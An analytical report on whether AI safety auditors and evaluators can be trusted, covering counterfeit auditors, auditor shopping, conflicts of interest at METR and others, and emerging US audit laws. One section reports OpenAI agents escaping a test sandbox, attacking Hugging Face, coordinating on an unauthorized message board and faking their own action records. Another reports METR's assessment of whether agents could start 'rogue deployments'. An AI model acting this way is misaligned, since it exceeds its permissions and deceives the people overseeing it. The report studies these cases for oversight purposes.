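Dishonest evaluators can make an honest evaluator's reports less useful, even when the honest evaluator works as carefully as before.

Suppose 80 of 100 AI developers have adequate safeguards and 20 don't. Without audits, a customer who picks a developer at random has an 80% chance of getting an adequate one. Suppose also that honest auditors pass 95% of the adequate developers and 10% of the inadequate ones. If they do all the audits, 76 adequate developers and two inadequate ones pass, so a developer that passed has a 97% chance of being adequate (76 of 78).

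Now add counterfeit auditors, who pass everyone, and assume that customers can't tell them from the honest ones. The value of a pass then depends on who hires the counterfeits:

| Who hires a counterfeit auditor | Adequate developers that pass | Inadequate developers that pass | Chance that a passing developer is adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 76 | 2 | 97% |
| A random half of all developers | 78 | 11 | 88% |
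| All the inadequate developers and half the adequate ones | 78 | 20 | Just under 80% |

A fall from 97% to 88% means that the share of passing developers who are inadequate rises from one in 39 to one in eight. When all the inadequate developers choose counterfeits, a pass is very slightly worse than no audit, because every inadequate developer has a pass and two adequate ones don't.

Those two developers are also the only ones that fail. When honest auditors did all the audits, 22 developers failed, and 18 of them deserved to. Once the inadequate developers have gone elsewhere, honest auditors fail only developers that should have passed.

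A customer who can identify the honest auditors loses nothing. If counterfeit auditors audit a random half of the developers, the honest auditors pass 38 adequate developers and one inadequate one, so 97% of the developers they pass are still adequate. If all the inadequate developers choose counterfeit auditors, every developer the honest auditors pass is adequate.

Honest auditors can still lose business. Suppose they charge $400,000 for an audit and the counterfeits charge $20,000. If customers treat the two reports alike, a developer with adequate safeguards that hires an honest auditor pays $380,000 more and takes a 5% risk of wrongly failing. Some developers will pay anyway, because they want to know whether their safeguards work. As others leave, the honest auditors have to shrink or cut their prices, which probably means testing less. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) makes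 a similar argument about used cars. Buyers who can't recognize a good car will pay only what an average car is worth, so owners of good cars stop selling and the average quality of the cars for sale falls.

### Trying again until an auditor says yes

A pass can lose value even when every auditor is honest, if developers can retry audits and hide their failures. An inadequate developer has a 10% chance of passing any one audit. If results are independent, its chance of at least one pass is 19% after two attempts, 41% after five and 65% after ten. If all 100 developers could try up to five times and stop at their first pass, practically all of the 80 adequate ones and about eight of the 20 inadequate ones would pass. The chance that a developer with a pass is adequate would fall to 91%.

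Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent. Auditors who use similar tests will tend to find the same flaws, which makes auditor shopping less effective. But a developer learns something from each failed audit, and might train its model to avoid the behavior the auditor caught without fixing the underlying weakness.

Earlier failures should greatly lower a reader's confidence in a pass. With the same numbers, a pass on the first attempt supports 97% confidence, a pass after one failure 68%, and a pass after two failures only about 10%. A reader who knew of even one failure should trust the developer less than a developer that had never been audited.

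*Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) models this problem for bond issuers who buy several ratings and choose which to publish. When investors know that a rating exists, the issuer has to disclose it, presumably because investors would otherwise assume the worst. Issuers can publish selectively only when investors are unsure whether other ratings exist. Sensible investors then discount published ratings to allow for the bias, but they can't tell which issuers hid ratings, so the discount also falls on issuers that hid nothing.

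### Why a sign must cost the impostor more

Honest auditors would like a sign that sets them apart from dishonest ones. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, analyzed when such a sign works, using the example of employers who can't tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. His main condition is that the sign must be harder or more expensive for less productive applicants to get. If it is equally hard and expensive for everyone, all applicants have the same reason to get it, and employers learn nothing from it.

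In his numerical example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. Education makes nobody more productive, but an amount *y* of it costs the less productive workers *y* in money and effort, and the more productive workers *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required amount of education and 1 to everyone else.

Suppose the employer requires 1.5. A more productive worker who meets the requirement is left with 1.25 after the cost of education (2 minus 0.75), which beats the 1 that uneducated workers get. A less productive worker would be left with only 0.5, so they don't get the education. The employer therefore pays everyone what they are worth, even though the education was useless in itself. Any requirement between 1 and 2 has this effect. If the employer requires only 0.8, everyone gets the education and it stops being informative. If the employer requires 2.5,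 nobody gets it.

Raising the requirement from 1.2 to 1.8 would leave the more productive workers worse off without giving the employer any new information. The best requirement is therefore the lowest one that still deters impostors.

A high entry fee does little to separate honest auditors from counterfeits. If looking honest brings an auditor an extra $500,000 a year, counterfeits will pay a $50,000 registration fee, while a $600,000 fee would keep out honest auditors too. Publishing detailed test records is a better sign of honesty, because an honest auditor already has the records and a counterfeit would have to do the tests or invent convincing results. Giving some clients failing results is also a fairly good sign. An honest auditor loses some business by doing this, but a counterfeit loses the main reason clients hire it.

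These cost differences can disappear. A language model can now write a long, specific report for about a dollar, so such a report is weaker evidence that the evaluator did any testing than it used to be.

In Spence's model, employers eventually learn how productive their workers are and stop paying for a signal that no longer indicates productivity. People who rely on AI safety audits may not get that correction for years.

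### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

Website seals show how a certification can stay in use after it has stopped being useful. In the 2000s, TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year for a certificate that they followed its privacy rules. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) points out that a seal is informative only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones, and tests this on about half a million popular websites.

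His data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each website a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. By these measures, 5.4% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it. One certified site, which promised free gifts, led to 485 emails a week from many different senders.

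TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study's conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true and the study still right if untrustworthy sites were especially keen to apply. A better objection is that TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy, while Edelman mostly measured junk mail and unwanted software, so a site could obey the rules and still fail his test. He also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But visitors probably took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, and if so, it misled them.

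The seal seems to have become less reliable over time. None of the 28 sites that had it in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 that had it in January 2006. Edelman judged the old lists by how the sites behaved later, so the trend is approximate. He suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, and that worse sites could then profit from it because users were slow to notice the change. Some users may never have noticed, which would also help a worthless seal survive.

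BBBOnLine, which offered a rival seal, evaluated each applicant in more detail. Only three of the 287 sites with its seal in Edelman's data were untrustworthy, although that is too few sites to show that the seal was better than chance. BBBOnLine built up a backlog of applicants and later closed its privacy program to new ones, apparently because so few sites had joined. This is roughly what the worked example predicts for a strict certifier with a lax competitor, but BBBOnLine's slow approvals may have hurt it as much as the competition did.

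### When two evaluators disagree in public

A developer that fails an honest audit could also publish a passing report from a friendly auditor. In the worked example, a developer that fails its only audit has an 18% chance of being adequate. A reader who knows that counterfeit auditors pass everyone should ignore the friendly report, since the failure must have come from an honest auditor. But a reader who believes both auditors are honest should raise that estimate to 68%. The friendly report helps the developer only if readers make that mistake.

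Some governments invite zombie monitors to endorse flawed elections, and researchers have tested how people react when monitors disagree. *Competing Verdicts* (Morrison, Savun and colleagues, 2023) studied 328 monitored elections from 1990 to 2012 in countries that were not liberal democracies, counting protests, riots and other confrontations in the month after each vote. For an otherwise average election with two observer missions, its model predicts about 12 such events if both missions condemn the vote, and about two if one condemns it and the other approves.

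This difference is large, but it rests on only about 14 elections in which observers openly contradicted each other, according to the paper's summary figures. Governments that can find friendly observers may also be better at preventing protests in other ways. Morrison and colleagues adjusted for several such possibilities, including press censorship and election quality, and the difference remained.

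They also ran an experiment in Turkey in December 2022 with 583 people recruited through Facebook ads. Participants read about a future presidential election decided by one percentage point. Some read that the OSCE and the Organization of Turkic States had both condemned the vote, and others read that one had condemned it and the other had approved it. Conflicting verdicts raised agreement that the election was free and fair by 0.23 points on a five-point scale, but this could fairly easily be chance. They lowered agreement that the losers would be right to protest by 0.34 points, a more robust result. Conflicting verdicts may therefore discourage action even if they don't change beliefs very much. Only 14% of the participants supported the governing party, so the experiment mainly shows how opponents of the government react.

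Low-quality observers can have this effect because few people know who they are. Morrison and colleagues cite research in Africa that found few citizens could name particular observer missions and many confused observers with election officials. In 2018, Cambodia's government barred the main opposition party from an election and hosted politicians from European populist parties, whom it presented as "EU observers". One of them, from the UK Independence Party, said of the opposition, "I know nothing about it".

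A newer study found that citizens were harder to sway. Özkaraca and Pratt (2026), in *Blaming the Refs*, asked about 1,000 Kenyans to imagine a disputed presidential election in 2032. Reading that the European Union or the African Union had condemned the vote lowered participants' average rating of it by about two points on a 0-to-10 scale. Some participants then read that the government had accused the observers of relying on biased sources. Others read that it had cited an approving report from the East African Community, a regional organization with a record of low-quality monitoring. On average, neither reply restored trust. Strong supporters of the incumbent found the replies convincing, while opponents trusted the election even less.

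The two experiments made different comparisons, which may explain part of the disagreement. In Turkey, the friendly verdict replaced one of two critical ones, while in Kenya the government added a friendly verdict alongside the critical one. The Kenyan version is closer to what a developer could do after a bad audit, since the developer could commission another report but couldn't make the auditor withdraw the first.

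Özkaraca and Pratt also presented the Kenyan dispute to 205 current and former US foreign policy officials, in a simulated meeting of the National Security Council. The critical report lowered their confidence in the election by 25 points out of 100. Attacking the observers restored about eight of those points, as did citing the friendly report. These results are suggestive at best, because neither gain reached the usual threshold for statistical significance and only about 2% of the people contacted took part.

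The two replies had different side effects. Officials who read the attack became less willing to continue American aid to Kenya. Those who read about the friendly report did not, and they mentioned uncertainty more often when explaining their recommendations.

Professionals were easier to sway than voters. Özkaraca and Pratt suggest that the officials knew less about Kenya at first hand, which left more room for doubt. An insurer or a hospital that reads two conflicting AI audits is probably in a similar position, since it can't inspect the model and may be worse off if it rejects a sound product. If so, a developer with an unfavorable audit would do better to publish a more favorable one than to attack the auditor.

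## How dependent are today's AI evaluators on those they judge?

AI evaluators may depend on the companies they judge even if those companies don't pay them. Evaluators need access to unreleased models and often permission to publish, and many of their staff have friends or former colleagues at the companies. Each tie is a conflict of interest, which gives an evaluator a reason to soften a finding but doesn't show that it did. Most documented cases in AI show only a conflict of interest, but in a few, a developer's influence changed what the public read.

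### The math test that OpenAI paid for

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, released a set of very hard math problems called FrontierMath in November 2024. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch did not disclose until that day that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, according to *Epoch AI Faces Criticism Over OpenAI Funding Transparency for FrontierMath*. People who had helped create the benchmark were among those who criticized Epoch.

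OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said its contract had kept it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and conceded that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. It also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems, but outsiders had no way to check this.

When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, well below OpenAI's December result. Differences between the tests could explain the gap. The public version was not the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI may have let its version compute for longer, and the set of problems had changed. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's money altered a score, but it did create a conflict of interest, which secrecy made worse.

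Epoch now names OpenAI as the funder and withholds the solutions to 50 problems from it. Withholding them is a useful check, but it reliably detects only large differences in performance. If a model solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and only 10% of the other 50, chance would rarely explain the gap, but it could easily explain a gap between 25% and 20%.

### Twenty-seven attempts at a leaderboard

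Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by popular vote. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one, and the site turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that a few large developers could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score they chose. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

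This has the same effect as auditor shopping, even though there is only one auditor. If random error in a score has a standard deviation of 10 points and a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model, the highest-scoring copy will be, on average, about 20 points above the model's true level. Real versions differ, so part of the gain from choosing the best one is genuine.

The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about 20% of all the data from the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received about 30% combined. Developers can use such data to train models that please the site's voters.

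The site's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors and that any developer could submit versions for testing. They said that a company that chose to test more was not treating the others unfairly, and that publishing scores for models the public couldn't use made no sense. But choosing the best of many scores favors the developers that test most, even if all of them may test as often as they like. Some of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, although that doesn't affect the statistics.

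The rules themselves could raise a published score, which makes this more than a conflict of interest. The two sides disagree about how much the rules raised scores, and nobody has shown that the operators meant to favor anyone. The site has since become a company that sells evaluations to AI developers, so it now also has a financial tie to them.

### What METR refuses and what it accepts

METR has tried to avoid financial ties. It lives mostly on donations and doesn't accept them from AI companies or from the employees of frontier developers. This policy is expensive because METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at those developers, as its founder, Beth Barnes, has pointed out. So far donors have covered the cost. METR's *Updates* reports that the organization raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

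Apollo Research, another evaluator, disagrees with this approach. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid, as in larger and better-established industries. Apollo has a point, since most evaluators can't expect to raise $71 million from donors.

METR does accept free use of developers' models. In an August 2026 investigation, it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits over six days. That is less than 1% of $71 million, so METR could probably have paid. But it could not have bought the internal records it analyzed with those credits, because only OpenAI had them.

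### What METR gave up for access

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes this dependence candidly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let METR test their most capable internal models and read private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to stop.

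The report did not need the companies' approval, an improvement on some earlier agreements. But each company could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its private information. If the company with the worst results had withdrawn, readers would have seen a report on the other three, with no explanation of its absence.

METR says it relies on "strong working relationships with companies" and that this affected its judgment calls. It had a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

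By METR's own account, its need for access changed what it published, although it stands by its conclusions. A careful evaluator might well drop a weak and marginal claim anyway. Leaving out comparisons is a bigger loss, because a customer choosing between developers wants to know which is safer.

Evaluators could instead assume the worst about companies that withhold information. In a post about outside risk assessment, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, says a project called AI Lab Watch did something like this. It rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. He says Redwood mostly avoids METR's problem because it doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers.

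METR gained much deeper access to Anthropic in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members received company hardware and workspace, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

Anthropic says independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial requirement. Operational dependence is harder to rule out when a team works on Anthropic's equipment and would lose most of its access to information about the company if Anthropic ended the arrangement.

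Gyges (2026) made this objection a month earlier in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, after Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replied that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. This is a strong reason not to treat METR as a regulator, but a weaker reason to disregard its reports, since an evaluator with no power to compel anyone can still find things out. For example, a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

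Anthropic's other evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Anthropic's Claude models. Accenture is far too large to depend on this work, and there is no sign that it has altered a finding, but it would be awkward for Accenture to criticize a business partner.

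### Who decides what an evaluator may publish

METR's first tests of GPT-4 and Claude were under non-disclosure agreements, and METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. For this reason, among others, *Clarifying METR's auditing role* insists that nobody should describe those tests as audits. The terms have since improved, though unevenly:

| METR's work | What the developer could do | What happened |
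|---|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Keep the findings secret | METR called the tests informal pilots |
| Report on four companies, early 2026 | Withdraw silently, or redact its own private information | Some supporting detail disappeared without a specific note |
| OpenAI incident, August 2026 | Define the dates covered and redact private information | METR could quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning |
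| Review of misalignment risk at Anthropic, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | Anthropic did neither |
| Review of automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact private information, but METR could say so | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

The OpenAI case shows how much a developer can influence an investigation without changing its conclusions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher to investigate. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their 91-page analysis came out on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account.

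METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Some had learned to fake parts of the records of their own actions.

But the investigation covered only seven agreed questions and a period that OpenAI had defined. METR could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its planned fixes were adequate, or how the behavior had arisen in training. The scope also excluded agents' use of such message boards during training from May and the continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13, both of which OpenAI had described elsewhere. OpenAI added one of the seven questions, on whether the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behavior.

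METR depended on OpenAI's tools too. The records were so long that METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the hacking tests, to search for faked records. METR reports that these searches missed some cases. The model probably missed them because the faking was complicated, not because it was protecting anyone, but an investigator would ideally have a choice of tools.

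OpenAI also helped in ways the agreement didn't require. METR first had two days on OpenAI's premises. When it complained about gaps in the data, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied much fuller records.

OpenAI commented on the draft, and METR made changes to its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR says it knew the report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. This affected its judgment calls about what to write and redact, although it stands by its substantive claims. Nobody has documented a conclusion that changed as a result of these influences.

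A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted evaluators to have, by law if necessary, the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash.

### Can METR publish bad news?

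Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October 2026 review of its claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

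They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

Anthropic redacted nothing. METR says it made minor changes, mostly to wording, in response to the company's comments and changed none of its conclusions. This is good evidence that METR can publish findings unwelcome to a developer, even when the contract allows the developer to block publication.

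METR's review doesn't show how it would behave under more pressure. METR agreed with Anthropic's main claim, so the company could publish the review as a sign of openness with little risk. Telling Anthropic that its models were too dangerous to use would be a harder test. The public sees only published reviews, so one permitted publication can't show how often a developer would use a veto.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but this time thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

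Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public version with what METR could see. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two, though the company said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

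In an accompanying assessment, most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until October 2025, although a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. METR acknowledged that the redactions left readers relying on this judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

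The redactions didn't alter METR's finding, but they made it harder for outsiders to distinguish it from one that a captured evaluator might have reached. Shlegeris calls this practice "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult. An evaluator draws a public conclusion from private evidence, and readers have to trust that the evidence supports it.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, is uneasy about that. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. She thinks that the science of how AI might escape human control is too young and that companies rarely make structured claims that an auditor could confirm or refute.

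### Friends, spouses and effective altruism

Many people who evaluate AI models know the people who build them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself from evaluating Anthropic if the METR employees who deal with the company had to be as independent as the law requires accountants to be. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

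These ties became a political issue after the Hugging Face investigation. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that one of the lead outside investigators was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Christiano had also founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as an evaluation team. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to join METR.

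A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Axios covered the appointment on September 9, two weeks after METR published its report. The reply rules out the simplest version of the charge, that an investigator was judging a company while her husband sat on its foundation's board. But the spokesperson didn't say when he and OpenAI began discussing the position. No one has pointed to a finding that was changed by the marriage, so this is evidence only of a possible conflict of interest.

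AI companies and safety officials say the research community has always been small, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to judging what models can do. That is probably true today, but it also means that an evaluator's next job, or a friend's, may be at a company the evaluator is judging. A ban on hiring from developers would remove that tie, but it would also remove much of the available expertise.

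Some critics object to a shared outlook more than to particular friendships. Effective altruism is a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, and some of its members have long worried that AI could cause a catastrophe. Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR and other evaluators for their ties to the movement, and that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the top AI companies.

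In a broad attack posted on X, Bass (2026) claimed that METR was effectively on Anthropic's payroll. He said that a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz holds more than $7 billion in Anthropic stock and finances organizations that finance METR. He offered no evidence there that Anthropic pays METR, and METR's published list of supporters doesn't name the foundation. But the list is incomplete, and it includes pooled funds, whose donors are harder to trace.

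A narrower version of the charge has better support. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Jaan Tallinn had led its first large funding round and that Eric Schmidt had taken part. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. METR lists both organizations among its supporters. If the two men have kept their shares, a METR report that badly hurt Anthropic could cost them money. But they may care more about an accurate warning than about the shares, since they chose to fund an organization that looks for dangers. This conflict of interest is more remote than that of a developer paying its auditor directly, and there is no evidence that it has altered a finding.

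Critics often combine two accusations that predict opposite mistakes. METR's staff would understate the risk from Anthropic's models if they were protecting friends there, and overstate it if they were promoting fear of AI. METR's October review found that the risk was low but that Anthropic's argument for that conclusion was inadequate, which fits neither accusation very well. A shared outlook could still affect which dangers evaluators look for. A team that worries mostly about losing control of AI may spend little time on fraud or discrimination, and a review of its conclusions would not reveal the gap.

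### When a developer buys the tester

In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Scale's chief executive left to lead Meta's AI work. Scale mostly supplies training data, but it also helped create Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark, and ranks AI models, including those of Meta's competitors, on its own leaderboards.

There is no evidence that Scale changed any scores afterward, but some of Meta's rivals cut back their work with Scale, apparently because they didn't want Meta to learn about their research. An evaluator needs developers to trust it with secrets, and it can lose that trust even if it doesn't falsify results.

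OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, whose open-source software many companies used to test AI applications for security flaws. OpenAI said the software would remain open source. Users can therefore inspect the tests and run them on any model, including OpenAI's, which limits what a biased owner could hide. They have less control over which tests the company develops next. As with Scale, the purchase created a conflict of interest, but nobody has documented an altered finding.

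Buying an evaluator can also remove it from the market without corrupting it. If a developer hires a small firm's best people to improve its own testing, its models may become safer, while other companies lose an outside tester. The field has a few hundred specialists, so a handful of such purchases could noticeably reduce the supply of outside testing.

### Evaluators that answer to a government

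Government institutes don't depend on developers for money, but they answer to politicians, who may want domestic companies to look safe or foreign ones to look dangerous. METR also has a limited tie to government, as it receives some money from Britain's AI Security Institute and from a contract with the European AI Office.

Governments have already changed the priorities of the two best-known AI safety institutes. In February 2025, Britain's government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. These decisions affected which risks the institutes study, but they don't show that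 anyone rewrote a result.

In September 2025, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. Lutnick presented this as proof of American dominance in AI. The finding suited his department, but that alone is weak evidence of bias. Shlegeris classes the evaluation as one whose conclusions did not rest on withheld facts. Outsiders can also download DeepSeek's models and run their own tests, which they can't do when a government tests an unreleased American model.

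That kind of testing now has an official framework in the United States, but the public can't read it. An executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement that gives the government early access to the most advanced models. In a September letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 28 organizations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, urged President Trump to publish the framework. They accept that officials may need to withhold some details for national security, but ask for the standards, the requirements and an account of how the process works.

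The letter warns that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench them and encourage regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulators. Secrecy could also hide government pressure on developers. Suppose officials clear one developer's model in three days and hold a rival's for 30. The second model might be more dangerous, or its maker might have annoyed the White House. Without a published standard, outsiders couldn't tell which, and an honest official couldn't easily prove the delay was justified.

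The framework gives officials power over companies whose cooperation they want, with very little outside scrutiny. In November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. There is no public evidence that officials have altered a test result under it.

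## Whom do the new AI audit rules accept as an auditor?

The US government's testing framework is secret, but legislators and officials have published several other rules for outside checks on AI developers. Of these, only an Illinois law will legally require AI safety audits, starting in 2028. The first auditors should arrive sooner, because six companies have promised the White House that each will hire one by December 31, 2026. The published promise sets no qualifications for these auditors.

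### What is law and what isn't

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Its audit rule applies to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. California and New York also make large developers publish safety plans, but the law firm Cooley notes that neither state's frontier AI law requires an audit.

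California instead passed two laws in September 2026 about the auditors themselves. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate qualified auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Under AB 1405, anyone who sells audits of a company's controls for complying with state law will have to join a public registry. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for IVOs and until January 1, 2029 to open the registry. Neither law requires a company to hire an auditor. METR reviews developers' claims about risk, not their compliance with state law, so it probably wouldn't have to register for its current work.

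Some descriptions of SB 813 are out of date. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows the final text below a summary of an earlier version that would have created a state commission on AI safety standards. Legislators removed the commission from the bill in late August.

The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* only orders a study of whether a system of independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be feasible, with a report due by November 1, 2026. Some coverage wrongly credits the state with creating such a system, perhaps because of titles like FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026).

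Two proposals in Congress, neither of them law, would have the federal government license IVOs. The draft Great American AI Act, released in June 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would give that power to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Obernolte's July bill, the FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*, 2026), would give it to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department.

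The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on December 3 on dates for its commitments. They have until the end of the year to hire an external auditor, but the auditor has no deadline to finish. The White House is considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

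The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Here is how the rules compare:

| Rule | Who may audit | Who picks and pays | Conflicts barred | What the public sees | Who can remove an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
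| Illinois SB 315 | Anyone with "demonstrated competence" | The developer | A financial interest on either side, or pay tied to results | A summary and a redacted report | Nobody named in the audit provisions |
| California SB 813 | IVOs designated by the state | The assessed company may pay | Dependence on the company, or pay tied to results | The criteria for IVOs, but not necessarily any audit | A state agency |
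| California AB 1405 | Anyone who registers | Normally the audited company | Ties that impair independence, auditing one's own work, and job talks during the audit | The auditor's registration details | A state agency, except for accountants |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Anyone with "demonstrated competence" | The developer | As in Illinois | A summary and a redacted report | Nobody named in the audit provisions |
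| FRONTIER Act, assessment every six months | Licensed IVOs | The developer picks, and the bill leaves pay open | Dependence on the AI industry, with details left to regulations | A summary and a redacted report | The Commerce Department |
| White House accord | Any external auditor | The developer | None in the published deadlines | Nothing promised in the published deadlines | Nobody |
| EU code | "Adequately qualified" independent evaluators | The developer | Lack of independence | Summaries, where the code calls for them | Nobody, but EU officials can run their own tests |

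### How an auditor proves its competence

In Illinois, the developer decides which auditors are competent. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. A small firm could probably meet this requirement by having once contracted a former METR researcher. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the field has not yet agreed on any for AI safety.

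If a developer hires an unqualified auditor, the state can presumably fine it. DLA Piper puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations. A $1 million fine would be less than 0.2% of a covered developer's yearly revenue.

The FRONTIER Act copies the Illinois wording almost exactly for its yearly audits. The audits would cover developers that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed IVO.

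Getting that license would be much harder than qualifying in Illinois. An applicant would have to submit a plan describing its benchmarks, methods, subcontractors, and the technical qualifications of the staff it planned to use. The under secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate before granting a license, and could consult expert panels on particular dangers.

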